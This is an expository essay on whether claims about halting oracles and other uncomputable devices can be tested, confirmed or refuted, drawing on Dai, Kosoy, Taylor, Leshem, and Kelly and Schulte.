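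The reason is a theorem of Alfred Tarski's, which Dai applies in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*. If a formula in a sufficiently rich language picked out exactly the true sentences of that language, we could use it to write a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly if it was not. So no such formula exists. A finite description of the device in that language would supply one, so no such description exists either. A prior built on the language gives the device probability zero, whereas Dai thinks a person would give the aliens' claim a small but positive probability.

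Yudkowsky suspected that the device was impossible. If it reported every truth about the universe, someone could ask it whether it was about to output "no", and either answer would be false. Dai replied that the device only has to report the truths of a fixed logic, which don't include facts about the device.

Another of Dai's arguments applies to any probability distribution $P$. Let $x$ be the smallest integer to which $P$ gives a probability below $1/(3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3)$, where $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ is a tower of exponents with more than seven trillion 3s. This description of $x$ is very short, so a prior that favours simple things should make $x$ far more probable than $P$ does. The argument resembles Berry's paradox about the smallest integer that nobody can define in a given number of words.

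Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, gives a version that doesn't rely on intuitions about simplicity. One distribution dominates another if it gives every object at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. For any $P$, he defines

$$P'(x) = \begin{cases} 3^{-n} & \text{if } x \text{ is the smallest integer with } P(x) < 1/(3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow n),\\ c\,P(x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

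with $c$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. As $n$ grows, $P'$ exceeds $P$ by factors that increase without limit, so $P$ does not dominate $P'$. The definition of $P'$ needs a language at most one level richer than the definition of $P$.

Critics objected that the description of $x$ is useless for computing $x$, and asked why a prior should reward it. Dai answered that we can't rule out uncomputable physics that would let someone build a device that finds $x$ and shows it to us. Dai's argument therefore depends on the same possibility as the alien box, and gives little independent reason to take that possibility seriously.

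These arguments show that any prior we can define omits some hypotheses that we could define in a richer language. But if every prior has this defect, it can't be a reason to prefer one prior to another. Designers worried about halting oracles in particular can give them a weight of 1% and leave the rest of the prior as it is. They could also let the agent extend its language whenever it meets something it can't describe, but if they fix the rule for extending it in advance, Dai's argument applies to everything the rule could let the agent describe.

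### What the scientists could test

Hal Finney replied to Dai's story by asking how strong the scientists' evidence could be. They could ask the box about problems they had already solved, but then success might only mean that it was a somewhat better computer than theirs. Or they could ask about problems they couldn't solve and check the answers. Computer scientists call problems whose solutions are easy to check NP. Most believe that some NP problems are hard to solve, but nobody has proved it. If the aliens had found a fast method for all of NP, an ordinary computer in the box could pass every such check. Finney found this much easier to believe than a real halting oracle, and he added that a box that solved every problem the scientists gave it would probably be worth the money anyway.

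Dai suggested that the testers first choose a random solution and then construct a hard problem that has that solution, such as a map on which they already know the shortest route through all the cities. They can then score answers to problems they could never have solved themselves. This improves the test, but if P equals NP, finding the shortest route is easy too, so a fast ordinary computer would still pass.

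The scientists can rule out impostors one at a time. Suppose they suspect that the box runs each program for a trillion steps and outputs "never stops" if the program is still running. They can ask about a program that counts to two trillion and then stops. A genuine oracle would output "stops", while the impostor would output "never stops". Every computable impostor gives a wrong answer about some program, so none of them is interaction-equivalent to a halting oracle. The claim that the box is genuine therefore meets the weakest form of the testability criterion. But after any finite number of questions, infinitely many impostors remain, including one with a built-in list of the correct answers to those questions.

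Proofs would help a tester check the box's answers. If a program stops, a record of its run is a proof. But Leitsch and colleagues show that no computable function of a program's length limits how long the shortest proof may be. If there were such a limit, a computer could solve the halting problem by listing every possible proof up to that length. The shortest proof may therefore be far too long for any tester to read. For programs that never stop, no computable system of proof covers all of them.

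Their own suggestion is to test the box on programs that people have already proved to stop and others already proved not to. A wrong answer would refute the claim, provided that the box isn't supposed to make random errors. If all the answers were right and the box took no longer on cases with long proofs than on those with short ones, it would at least be behaving differently from any known method of proof. They conclude that we could get only heuristic information about such a box, since a test can check only finitely many of the infinitely many answers the claim covers.

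### Can a computable mind believe in the box?

Kosoy doubts that the claim has any content beyond such tests. In a later online debate about whether rationality has a simple mathematical theory, she asked what it means to have a box that solves the halting problem. Our brains are not halting oracles, so we can only confirm that the box passes the computable tests we think of, and many boxes that are not oracles would pass too. She concluded that, from our point of view, the world contains only computable processes.

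She wanted an AI to take advantage of a useful box by using computable hypotheses about how the box's output relates to the AI's other observations. One hypothesis might be that when the box outputs "never stops", the program will still be running whenever anyone checks. An AI that has learned this can rely on the box without representing the full solution to the halting problem.

One critic objected that her argument would also exclude ordinary computers too powerful for us to check. Chow had raised a similar worry in 2004, in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, about an argument that Davis credits to the logician Dana Scott. The argument is that no finite set of measurements can verify a halting oracle. Chow liked it but noticed that it also seems to prove that nobody can know that a pocket calculator multiplies, since we can check only finitely many products and the calculator might do something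 else with the rest.

Kosoy accepted part of this objection, agreeing that a person with a finite life can't verify an arbitrary ordinary computer to any desired degree of certainty. But she saw a difference in principle, because we can become ever more confident that a device computes a given computable function, whereas no sequence of computable tests can make us ever more confident that it computes a given uncomputable one. A weak tester can also sometimes check a much stronger ordinary computer by questioning it, without repeating its work.

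Leitsch and colleagues give an example of such an interactive proof. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose the box outputs that two large graphs are not isomorphic. The tester secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles its labels and gives the result to the box, which must identify the graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful box can always do this. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled copy contains no information about which one the tester picked, so the box has a one-in-two chance of being correct. Its chance of being correct in all 20 rounds of such a test is about one in a million. The tester only has to shuffle labels and never has to compare the graphs.

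In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that fast testers can check every problem in PSPACE this way, meaning every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Kosoy added that a tester can go further with two boxes that can't communicate, or with one box whose memory the tester can reliably erase, though it is unclear how anyone could be sure of these conditions. All of these problems are computable, so these protocols can verify computers stronger than the tester, but not halting oracles. An exception came after the debate, in 2020, when Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues proved that two separated boxes sharing quantum entanglement could convince a fast tester that a program stops, even if it ran for longer than anyone could wait. The same kind of protocol can't work for all programs that never stop.

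Another critic thought Kosoy's standard for belief was too high. The critic imagined a machine said to take half a second over its first step, a quarter over its second, and so on, so that it finished infinitely many steps within one second. Scientists could examine its memory whenever a program stopped. If the cleverest tests found no fault, the critic argued, it would be reasonable to accept that the machine worked as described and to rewrite physics. Insisting that it must still fail somewhere the tests couldn't reach would begin to sound like a "God of the gaps" argument.

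Kosoy replied that a counterfeit based on non-standard arithmetic would pass the same tests. She conceded that an agent could, extremely slowly, become confident that a device belonged to some class of uncomputable devices, such as all those whose answers are consistent with the axioms of set theory. The agent would never learn which member of the class it had. She still saw no reason to put uncomputable hypotheses in the prior, because a computable checking procedure already describes the class.

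The same critic argued from simplicity. "The box is right about every program" is a short theory, while "the box is right about every program that humans can check, and wrong about some others" needs an extra clause. He saw no reason to think that for every uncomputable theory there must be a computable one at least as simple. The same kind of reasoning favours believing that a ship still exists beyond the horizon, and I find it persuasive as an account of what people would believe. But Kosoy's hypothesis doesn't need the extra clause, because it predicts nothing about cases that nobody can check. The two sides therefore agree about what the scientists will observe, and more tests of the box would not settle their remaining disagreement, which is about whether a belief that goes further has any meaning for the agent.

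Chow thought the better question was whether we could ever come to believe that a machine was a halting oracle. In his example, someone asks the machine whether a program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of set theory, plus one very strong extra axiom, would ever stop. The output is "no". Chow wondered whether this should make us more confident in the axioms, more confident in the machine, or neither.

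If we allow probabilities for mathematical claims, it can do both. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the axioms are consistent and, independently, gives the machine a 50% chance of being genuine. A fake would output "no" half the time. The chance of a "no" is then $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. If the machine outputs "no", the probability that it is genuine rises to $0.45/0.7$, or about 64%, and the probability that the axioms are consistent rises to about 96%. This person has updated their belief in an uncomputable hypothesis without being able to work out what it predicts for most programs.

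### Bets that depend on uncomputable numbers

If a computable agent can have such beliefs, can it also profit from them? Yudkowsky argued in the 2009 discussion that it can't gain much. On his account, the purpose of the Solomonoff prior is to do as well as any computable way of making predictions, and a person who reasons about uncomputable things is still making predictions computably. If a computable predictor $\mu$ has weight $w$ in the mixture $M$, then $M(x) \ge w\,\mu(x)$ for every string of observations $x$, and so

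$$-\log_2 M(x) \le -\log_2 \mu(x) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w}.$$

The left side is the mixture's total surprise in bits. If $\mu$ has a weight of $2^{-100}$, the mixture's total surprise can never exceed $\mu$'s by more than 100 bits, however long the stream is and whether or not the world is computable. Dai agreed that a computable person couldn't beat the prior at prediction in this sense, although a person who thought with the help of a halting oracle might.

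He then looked for decisions in which the prior does worse. In his first example, an adversary with uncomputable powers uses Putnam's construction against the Solomonoff predictor. The predictor is wrong every time, while someone who always guesses 0 is right infinitely often. Yudkowsky answered that this comparison counts wrong guesses but ignores how confident the predictor was. He expected the predictor's probabilities to approach 50%, which would keep its total loss in bits small.

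Dai's next example needs no adversary and uses the busy beaver numbers, where $BB(n)$ is the largest number that a program of length $n$ can output before stopping. These numbers grow faster than any computable function. A stream contains $BB(1)$ ones, then a zero, then $BB(2)$ ones, a zero, $BB(4)$ ones, and so on. In each round, a bet on 1 always pays $2^{-100}$, and a bet on 0 pays 1 only if a zero appears. A person who knows how the stream works can't calculate when the next zero will come, but can prove that after the first few runs, always betting on 1 is better than continuing to bet on 0.

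The Solomonoff agent can lose by betting on simple patterns. For example, when a run of ones reaches twice the length of the previous run, the agent may give a zero more than a $2^{-100}$ chance of coming next and bet on it. It loses $2^{-100}$ each time such a bet fails, and it keeps making these bets in later runs, so its total loss grows without limit. The loss is still tiny compared with what the agent earns from the enormous runs of ones. Dai anticipated this objection and proposed a similar stream with much shorter runs.

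The person in this example wins by proving that one action is worth more than another without knowing the value of either. Abram Demski, another participant, suggested describing such beliefs as incompletely specified probabilities, since the person can prove only some facts about them. The winning policy, "always bet on 1", is computable and very simple. So the example counts against an agent that must choose its bets by maximizing expected payoff under the Solomonoff prior, but an agent can win without calculating anything uncomputable.

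## Three boxes whose claims differ in what can refute them

Dai's scientists could never confirm that the alien box was genuine, but a buyer might accept a weaker guarantee, that testing would eventually expose a fake. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, showed that whether this guarantee is possible depends on what the box has to output. In her setting, the tester is a computer program that can ask the box any question and run other programs for any length of time. The seller's claim that the box is genuine is refutable with certainty if some tester eventually rejects every fake and never rejects a genuine box.

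### A box that outputs only "stops" or "never stops"

The first box is an ordinary halting oracle, and a fake one can make two kinds of mistake. If it outputs "never stops" for a program that does stop, the tester can run the program until it stops, and anyone can check the result by running it for the same number of steps. If it outputs "stops" for a program that runs forever, running the program can't prove the mistake, because the program might still stop later. A box that always outputs "stops" makes only this second kind of mistake, so nobody could expose it just by running programs.

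Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, can prove that a simple endless loop never stops, which shows that the painted box is wrong about that loop. A tester that uses such proofs can catch every computable fake. For any such fake, the proof that no program solves the halting problem gives a program $D$ that does the opposite of what the fake outputs about $D$. If the fake outputs "never stops", $D$ stops, and running it reveals the mistake. If the fake outputs "stops", $D$ enters an endless loop, and the record of its run up to that point proves that it will never stop. The tester can find $D$ without any information about how the fake works, by going through all programs and all proofs in turn.

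A fake that escapes this tester must therefore be uncomputable. But the seller's claim is still not refutable with certainty, because a tester that caught every fake would let a computer solve the halting problem without any box. Suppose we want to know whether the seventh program stops. The computer runs the tester on every possible list of answers, using longer and longer lists. One of the two answers about the seventh program is wrong, so the tester must eventually reject each infinite list that contains it. Since each question has only two possible answers, the tester rejects all of these lists within some fixed number of questions. (Otherwise the unrejected lists would form an infinite tree with at most two branches at each point. Such a tree always contains an infinite path, which would be a fake that the tester never rejects.) The computer waits until the tester has rejected every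 list with one of the answers, and then outputs the other.

Letting the tester revise its answer doesn't help. Leshem (2006), in *An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis*, considers a box that supposedly outputs the digits of one particular uncomputable number, and proves that no program can decide in the limit whether it does.

We can see why by making such a tester stricter. Given the genuine digits, it accepts every time after some point, say the thousandth digit. If we make its first rejection after that point final, the new tester never rejects the genuine digits and rejects every other sequence, so it refutes the claim with certainty. No tester can do that, for the same reason as before.

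Leshem concludes that anyone who believes in a physical process of this kind has to revise Popper's account of how experiments refute theories. But his theorem covers only claims that fix every output of the box, and the claims about Taylor's other two boxes leave some outputs open.

### A box that must also name a number

When the second box says that a program stops, it must also give a number of steps within which the program will stop. Taylor calls this a constructive halting oracle, because constructive mathematics accepts that something exists only if there is a way to produce an example. The tester exposes a false "never stops" as before, and can now expose a false "stops" by running the program for the stated number of steps and finding that it is still going. Every fake makes one of these mistakes about some program, so a tester that works through all programs will catch it.

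Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can look for an exception and stop if it finds one. Leitsch and colleagues cite an estimate that 3,484 bits are enough for a program that settles the conjecture on one particular machine. If the first box outputs "stops" for this program, the buyer gets no exception to look at and cannot check the claim. If the second box outputs "stops within $n$ steps", the buyer can run the program for $n$ steps and either find an exception or show that the box was wrong.

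The number $n$ may be so large that no one could wait that long. Like the busy beaver numbers, the longest running times of programs that stop grow faster than every computable function, so the tester can't reject a number just for being enormous. Only a tester with unlimited time can refute the claim.

The argument against a tester for the first box fails here because each question now has infinitely many possible answers. The tester still rejects every wrong number, but larger numbers take longer, so no fixed number of steps is enough to reject them all.

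Taylor extends the idea to questions that are too hard even for a halting oracle. Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and nobody knows whether there are infinitely many pairs. If a box outputs "finitely many", it must also output a number beyond which there are supposedly no more pairs, and the tester wins by finding a larger pair. If the box outputs "infinitely many", the tester chooses a number and the box must output a larger pair, which the tester can check by arithmetic. A genuine box never loses this game, but the tester can beat a box that has given the wrong answer, either by searching for a pair beyond the box's number or by choosing larger and larger numbers until the box can't output a larger pair.

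Harder questions need games with more moves. For a statement of the form "there is an $x_1$ such that for every $y_1$ there is an $x_2$ such that for every $y_2$ ...", the box supplies each $x$, the tester supplies each $y$, and a calculation at the end decides who has won. If the box has taken the wrong side, some series of replies from the tester defeats it. The tester may be unable to work out those replies in advance, but if the box always makes the same move in the same position, the tester can restart the game and try every possible series. One of Taylor's readers pointed out that logicians already use such games to define what statements mean, in an approach called game semantics.

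The claim is refutable no matter how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate. Taylor took this as a strong argument against dismissing halting oracles as meaningless before looking at any evidence. Anyone who accepts refutable claims as meaningful would have to accept claims about halting oracles as meaningful too, even if physics gives good reasons to think they are false.

### A number that never ends

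Kosoy objected that no realistic agent can read an arbitrary whole number in one observation. Such an agent receives a limited number of digits per second, so the second box has to print its number one digit at a time. The tester doesn't know how long the number is, and a fake could keep printing digits indefinitely.

A crude fake could output "stops" for every program and then print nines forever, but a tester can catch it by proving that some program never stops. Kosoy's fake is harder to catch because it agrees with every such proof. The axioms of Peano arithmetic are true of the ordinary whole numbers, but also of other structures, called non-standard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. Some programs that really run forever count as stopping in such a model, after one of these extra numbers of steps.

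Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency. So there is a model in which all its axioms are true and yet a program that searches them for a contradiction eventually stops. A box based on this model outputs "stops" for the program and starts printing the number of steps, beginning with the last digit. Each digit is an ordinary one from 0 to 9, but the digits never end. The tester can't object after a million digits, because a genuine number might have two million. If the tester asks whether the number is larger than some ordinary number, the box always outputs "yes". The tester can't find a contradiction with Peano arithmetic either, since everything the box outputs is true in a model of the axioms.

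Making the box print the number of digits first doesn't solve the problem, because the box might never finish printing that number either. A fixed limit on the digits would wrongly reject genuine boxes, because any computable limit is too small for the running time of some program that stops.

A critic debating halting oracles with Kosoy replied that this counterfeit is an odd explanation for a sceptic to fall back on. Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that no program can do the arithmetic of a countable non-standard model. Someone who dismisses a halting oracle as a non-standard counterfeit therefore accepts that the box does something uncomputable. Kosoy had already conceded this.

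### The arbitration oracle

Taylor accepted Kosoy's objection and turned to boxes that answer each question with a single yes or no. Her third box, the arbitration oracle, must return the output, 0 or 1, of any program that stops, and may give either answer for a program that runs forever.

A fake box can now err only by answering 0 for a program that outputs 1, or the reverse. The tester exposes the mistake by running the program. To avoid getting stuck on a program that never stops, it runs many in parallel, giving each a few more steps in turn. The claim can be refuted with certainty, and Kosoy's objection doesn't apply because each answer is a single digit.

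No computable box satisfies the claim. Suppose a program $B$ did, and write a program $N$ that runs $B$ on $N$'s own text and outputs the opposite:

$$N = 1 - B(N).$$

$B$ always finishes, so $N$ finishes too. If $B$ gives 0 for $N$, $N$ outputs 1, and if $B$ gives 1, $N$ outputs 0. Either way, $B$ gives the wrong answer for a program that stops. So a claim about yes-or-no answers can be refutable with certainty even though only an uncomputable device could make it true.

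This doesn't contradict Leshem's theorem, because many different boxes are arbitration oracles. Their answers match for every program that stops and differ only for programs that don't.

Being refutable doesn't make the claim any easier to confirm. As Davis points out in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, any finite run of outputs is the start of some computable infinite sequence, so the tester can be certain of a mistake but can never rule mistakes out.

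### Why nothing stronger can be refuted

Taylor argues that if the answers are only yes or no, a tester can't refute claims about boxes stronger than this one, because an arbitration oracle is enough to build a convincing imitation of any stronger box.

To imitate a halting oracle, we start with the axioms of Peano arithmetic and add an axiom stating that the box is a halting oracle. We then go through all the statements in this language one by one, including those about the box's outputs. For each statement, we write a program that searches for a proof or disproof from the current axioms. The program outputs 1 if it finds a proof, outputs 0 if it finds a disproof, and runs forever if neither exists. We ask the arbitration oracle about this program, then add the statement to the axioms if the answer is 1 or its negation if the answer is 0.

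The arbitration oracle must return the right verdict on any statement the axioms settle, and either verdict is safe on a statement they leave open. So the list stays consistent if it started out consistent. If the imitation gives the answers on this list, a tester whose objections all rest on Peano arithmetic will never find a reason to reject it.

The imitation can still wrongly output "stops" for a program that runs forever, if no proof from the axioms shows that it runs forever. These are the mistakes of the first box that no tester can be sure of exposing. The imitation never outputs "never stops" for a program that stops, because a proof from the axioms can follow the program's run to the point where it stops.

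One reader pointed out that Taylor's oracle solves the consistent guessing problem, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had named in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*. Aaronson used the problem to teach J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 theorem that no consistent theory with a computable list of axioms can settle every statement about programs. If one could, a computer could search the theory's proofs until it found a proof or disproof of "this program outputs 1" and answer accordingly. The computer would then be a computable arbitration oracle, which is impossible. Aaronson later learned that a 1967 textbook by Stephen Kleene contained essentially the same argument.

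Aaronson's argument also works for theories that no computer could list. Any complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic yields an arbitration oracle, since someone who has the extension can look up the verdict on each program. Conversely, Taylor's construction uses an arbitration oracle to build such an extension, so the two tasks are equally hard. *On the Uniform Computational Content of Computability Theory* (2015) credits the underlying results to Carl Jockusch, Robert Soare and Robert Solovay. Logicians say that a device that can do either task has PA degree, where PA stands for Peano arithmetic.

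Aaronson wondered whether consistent guessing was easier than the halting problem. In the comments, Andrew Drucker offered a proof that it was, withdrew it because he had overlooked a case, and later repaired it with a known theorem. Another reader pointed out that a 1972 paper by Jockusch and Soare had linked the problem to completions of Peano arithmetic. Taylor found Drucker's proof hard to follow and gave her own in *the consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting*. She supposes that one fixed method could solve the halting problem using any arbitration oracle. Then any program that consults a halting oracle could be rewritten to consult an arbitration oracle instead, and the original would halt if and only if the rewritten program halted with every arbitration oracle.

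Taylor shows that a computer can confirm this last fact whenever it is true, by searching for a proof in propositional logic. A halting oracle could therefore determine in every case whether the search succeeds, and so decide which programs with a halting oracle stop. But no program with a halting oracle can decide that, because the usual proof that the halting problem is unsolvable also applies to such programs. So an arbitration oracle is not always enough to solve the halting problem.

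### Whether Peano arithmetic is the right judge

Taylor's readers asked why consistency with Peano arithmetic should be the standard. A tester might reasonably trust a stronger theory, which would let it catch more fakes. For example, ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so a tester that relies on ZFC will reject a box that outputs "stops" for the program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic.

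But an imitator can also start from ZFC. According to a comment on Taylor's later proof, a device that can build a model of Peano arithmetic can also build one of ZFC, if ZFC is consistent, so the imitation needs no more power than before. Choosing a stronger theory changes which imitations pass but does not make halting oracles refutable.

The ceiling doesn't depend on any theory of arithmetic. Suppose a tester refutes a claim about yes-or-no answers with certainty, and the claim is possible. Someone with an arbitration oracle can build a box that satisfies the claim, choosing its answers one at a time. Before each choice, they write a program that runs the tester on every way the answers could continue. The program outputs 0 if the tester rejects everything that follows a "yes", outputs 1 if it rejects everything that follows a "no", and otherwise runs forever. The oracle's answer about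 this program always gives a safe choice, so the tester never rejects the box. Since the tester rejects every box that doesn't satisfy the claim, this box must satisfy it.

*The complexity of completions in partial combinatory algebra* (2023) cites the general form of this result. A device has PA degree exactly if it can find a member of every non-empty set of infinite yes-or-no sequences whose non-members a program can reject. In the algebra where programs act on numbers, some combinations have no result because the program never stops. The paper shows that a device can extend this algebra to give every combination a result exactly if the device has PA degree.

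Taylor argued that giving the tester an arbitration oracle as well doesn't raise the ceiling, because a single arbitration oracle can imitate both the tester's oracle and the box at once. A reader noticed that the imitator then controls the tester's oracle, whereas a real tester might bring its own. Taylor thought a second, independent oracle was unlikely to help, but she wasn't sure how to prove it.

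The argument about the first box shows that, with some arbitration oracles, no tester can catch every fake halting oracle. If a tester could, we could try it on all possible lists of answers and use its arbitration oracle to solve the halting problem, but some arbitration oracles are too weak for that.

### Whether simplicity can decide

The same readers suggested that simplicity might favour the stronger claim. "This box is a halting oracle" is a short hypothesis that fits the data, while "this box uses an arbitration oracle to imitate a halting oracle" takes longer to describe. Taylor agreed that a Solomonoff prior extended to include such devices would probably favour the first hypothesis, but only by a constant factor. Further tests don't increase this factor if the imitation keeps passing them.

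Taylor distinguishes this kind of preference from refutation, which in principle has to overcome any lead, however large. A single answer that turned out to be wrong would do this. (In practice, she adds, refutation also relies on assumptions that nobody can refute, such as that the tester's memory is reliable.)

The constant factor applies to testers that can't work out how a genuine halting oracle would answer. An ideal Bayesian with uncomputable powers could calculate the predictions of both hypotheses, and would assign the halting-oracle hypothesis zero probability the first time the box falsely answered "stops". A computable agent can't rule out the hypothesis by observation, so it has to rely on simplicity instead.

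Taranovsky (2012), in *Testing Hypercomputers*, thinks we could trust a halting oracle on roughly these grounds, by combining correct-looking results with the view that nature is not perverse. He compares this to our reasons for believing that the world existed in 10,000 BC and did not come into being a year later looking as if it had. The comparison supports believing that the box is genuine, but it doesn't make the claim testable, since the two histories are just as hard to tell apart by experiment.

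Even if we trust a box, we may not know what its answers are about. Taranovsky imagines a computer that supposedly determines whether any statement of second-order arithmetic, which concerns real numbers as well as whole ones, is true. Its results seem fine, except that it outputs that all real numbers are constructible, meaning that they belong to a restricted universe of sets that Gödel defined. The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute this. We could accept it as a discovery about the real numbers, or conclude that the computer's answers concern only the constructible ones. Taranovsky prefers the second interpretation because he believes that non-constructible real numbers exist.

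## A theory that a computer can refute but cannot derive

A program can refute the claim that a box is an arbitration oracle, although no program could act as one. But that claim does not determine many of the box's answers. It is harder to see how a program could refute a hypothesis that predicts every observation if no program can compute those predictions. In 1995, Kelly and Schulte studied whether a program could do so and found that the answer depends on whether an observation has finitely or infinitely many possible values.

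Kelly and Schulte show that a program can test a hypothesis without deriving its predictions one at a time. The obvious test is to derive a prediction, compare it with the data and reject the hypothesis if they differ, but this fails when the program can't derive the predictions. Such a program goes wrong infinitely often, since a programmer could correct a finite number of errors with a lookup table. Each time, it either derives nothing and has to guess whether the data agreed with the hypothesis, or derives something false and may reject a true hypothesis or keep a false one.

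In their setting, a data stream is an endless sequence of observations, each coded as a whole number, and a hypothesis is the set of streams on which it is true. A complete hypothesis contains exactly one stream. After finite data $e$, a hypothesis predicts the value $o$ at step $n$ if every stream in the hypothesis that begins with $e$ has $o$ in position $n$. Testing a hypothesis against data is one problem, and working out its predictions by calculation alone is another. Their question is how hard the second can be when a program can solve the first.

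### Finitely many possible values

If a program refutes a complete hypothesis about the lamp that flashes red or green with certainty, we can use the program to find out what the hypothesis predicts for the fifth flash without looking at the lamp. We write down every possible sequence of $k$ flashes, run the program on each and cross out those it rejects. Then we increase $k$ and repeat until all the remaining sequences have the same colour in fifth place. That colour is the prediction, because the program never rejects the sequence that the hypothesis predicts.

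The search must end. If it didn't, the same infinite-tree argument that ruled out a tester for ordinary halting oracles would give an endless stream with the wrong fifth flash that the refuter never rejects, although the hypothesis is false on it. So the predictions are computable, though not quickly. If the refuter needs 100 flashes to reject a stream with a wrong fifth flash, the search covers about $10^{30}$ sequences.

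For an incomplete hypothesis, the same search ends if the hypothesis predicts a colour for the fifth flash and otherwise runs forever. A program can therefore confirm each prediction the hypothesis makes, but can't always discover that it makes no prediction for a particular flash. In one of Kelly and Schulte's examples, the $n$th flash is green whenever the $n$th program stops, and may have either colour otherwise. A tester can refute this hypothesis by finding a red flash whose corresponding program stops. But deciding which flashes it predicts to be green means deciding which programs stop, which is the halting problem.

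### Methods that only settle in the end

The result for complete hypotheses also holds if the program only verifies the hypothesis in the limit. If the hypothesis is true, such a program settles on "true" from some flash $N$ onwards. On any other stream, it never settles on "true". As with the tester for uncomputable digits, we can turn this program into a refuter by making its first answer other than "true" after flash $N$ final. The search through all sequences then yields the predictions. Nobody may know the right value of $N$, so the proof shows that a program for deriving the predictions exists but doesn't identify it.

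Leshem's theorem about uncomputable digits, published eleven years later, is the special case in which the tester must settle on the right verdict both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. For complete hypotheses, this requirement is no stricter, because a program can refute one with certainty exactly when it can verify it in the limit, and exactly when it can decide it in the limit.

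No method can verify a complete hypothesis with certainty. If a method receives the observations that the hypothesis predicts and eventually outputs "true", the next observation can still contradict the hypothesis. Kelly and Schulte attribute this argument to Sextus Empiricus, the ancient sceptic.

The remaining case is refutation in the limit, which covers the halting function. Suppose that the $n$th flash should be red if the $n$th program stops and green if it never does. After $m$ flashes, the tester runs the first $m$ programs for $m$ steps each and looks for mismatches, which are red flashes whose programs are still running and green flashes whose programs have stopped. If the first mismatch is at the same flash as it was one flash earlier, the tester answers "false", and otherwise it answers "true". If the hypothesis is true, every mismatch is due to a slow program that will eventually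 stop, so the first mismatch keeps moving and the tester keeps returning to the answer "true". If the hypothesis is false, the first flash that is actually wrong eventually becomes the first mismatch and stays there, so the tester settles on "false".

No program can do better than this, because if one could verify the halting function in the limit, the function would be computable. A program testing a genuine halting oracle therefore never settles on the conclusion that the oracle is genuine.

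### Ranking problems by their quantifiers

Kelly and Schulte compare the two problems using the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks a problem by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate in front of a condition that a program can check. "There is a step at which this program stops" needs one "there is", so it is in the class $\Sigma_1$. "Red never shows" needs one "for every", so it is in $\Pi_1$. "For every flash there is a later one that is red" is in $\Pi_2$, and its negation is in $\Sigma_2$. Each further alternation adds a level, and every level contains problems that are not in any lower level.

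E. M. Gold and Hilary Putnam showed in 1965 that the first two levels of the arithmetical hierarchy match the senses of testability. A program can verify with certainty what is in $\Sigma_1$ and refute with certainty what is in $\Pi_1$. In the limit, it can verify what is in $\Sigma_2$ and refute what is in $\Pi_2$. A problem that belongs to both classes on a level is decidable in the corresponding sense. This applies to both hypotheses about data and purely mathematical questions.

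Kelly and Schulte's main theorem is a table. Each row assumes that a program can test a hypothesis in a particular sense, and the entries give the best general guarantee about deriving the hypothesis's predictions.

| What a program can do with the hypothesis | Predictions of a complete hypothesis, finitely many values | Predictions of any hypothesis, finitely many values | Predictions of any hypothesis, infinitely many values |
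|---|---|---|---|
| Decide it with certainty | Case can't arise | Decidable with certainty | Refutable with certainty |
| Verify it with certainty | Case can't arise | Refutable with certainty | Refutable with certainty |
| Refute it with certainty | Decidable with certainty | Verifiable with certainty | No guarantee |
| Decide it in the limit | Decidable with certainty | Refutable in the limit | No guarantee |
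| Verify it in the limit | Decidable with certainty | Refutable in the limit | No guarantee |
| Refute it in the limit | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |

"No guarantee" means the predictions may lie beyond every level of the hierarchy. This can happen even for complete hypotheses when there are infinitely many values. For each of the other entries, some hypothesis has predictions as hard as the entry allows.

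An incomplete hypothesis can be hard to test even when its predictions are easy to derive. "Red shows only finitely often" predicts no particular flash, so there is nothing to derive, but no method can refute it in the limit. A demon who controls the lamp can defeat any method by showing green whenever the method answers "false" and red whenever it doesn't. If the method settles on "false", the lamp stays green from then on, so the hypothesis is true. If it never settles on "false", red shows infinitely often, so the hypothesis is false. When a hypothesis is complete, a program that can compute its predictions can test it by comparing them with the data.

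### Observations that can be any number

The search through all continuations no longer works when an observation can be any whole number. The refuter still rejects each wrong value eventually, but there are infinitely many wrong values at every step, so there may be no stage at which it has rejected them all.

A stricter version of Taylor's second box shows that both the proof and the conclusion are wrong. Suppose that for each program, the box must give the number of steps after which it stops, or "never". Only one list of answers is correct, so the hypothesis is complete. A program can refute it with certainty by running the programs and comparing the results with the box's answers, but no program can produce the list.

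A hypothesis can have uncomputable predictions even if two observations settle whether it is true. Suppose a meter shows the number of a program and then a second number $s$, and the hypothesis is that $s$ is either 0 or large enough for the program to stop within $s$ steps. A computer can check this by running the program for $s$ steps. But after the first reading, the hypothesis requires $s$ to be 0 exactly when the program never stops, which no algorithm can determine for every program.

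For predictions beyond the whole hierarchy, Kelly and Schulte adapt a construction by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays. In simplified form, the hypothesis describes an endless list of verdicts on mathematical statements. The statements on level 1 say that a certain program stops on a certain input. A statement on level $n+1$ says that some member of a family of level-$n$ statements is false. If $v$ stands for the verdict, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the list has to satisfy

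$$v_{n+1}(x) = 1 \iff v_n(x,k) = 0 \ \text{ for some } k.$$

Each verdict of 1 comes with a number. On level 1 it is the exact number of steps the program takes, and on higher levels it is the smallest $k$ that makes the statement true. Each observation is one verdict with any accompanying number, and the list mixes the levels so that every statement eventually appears.

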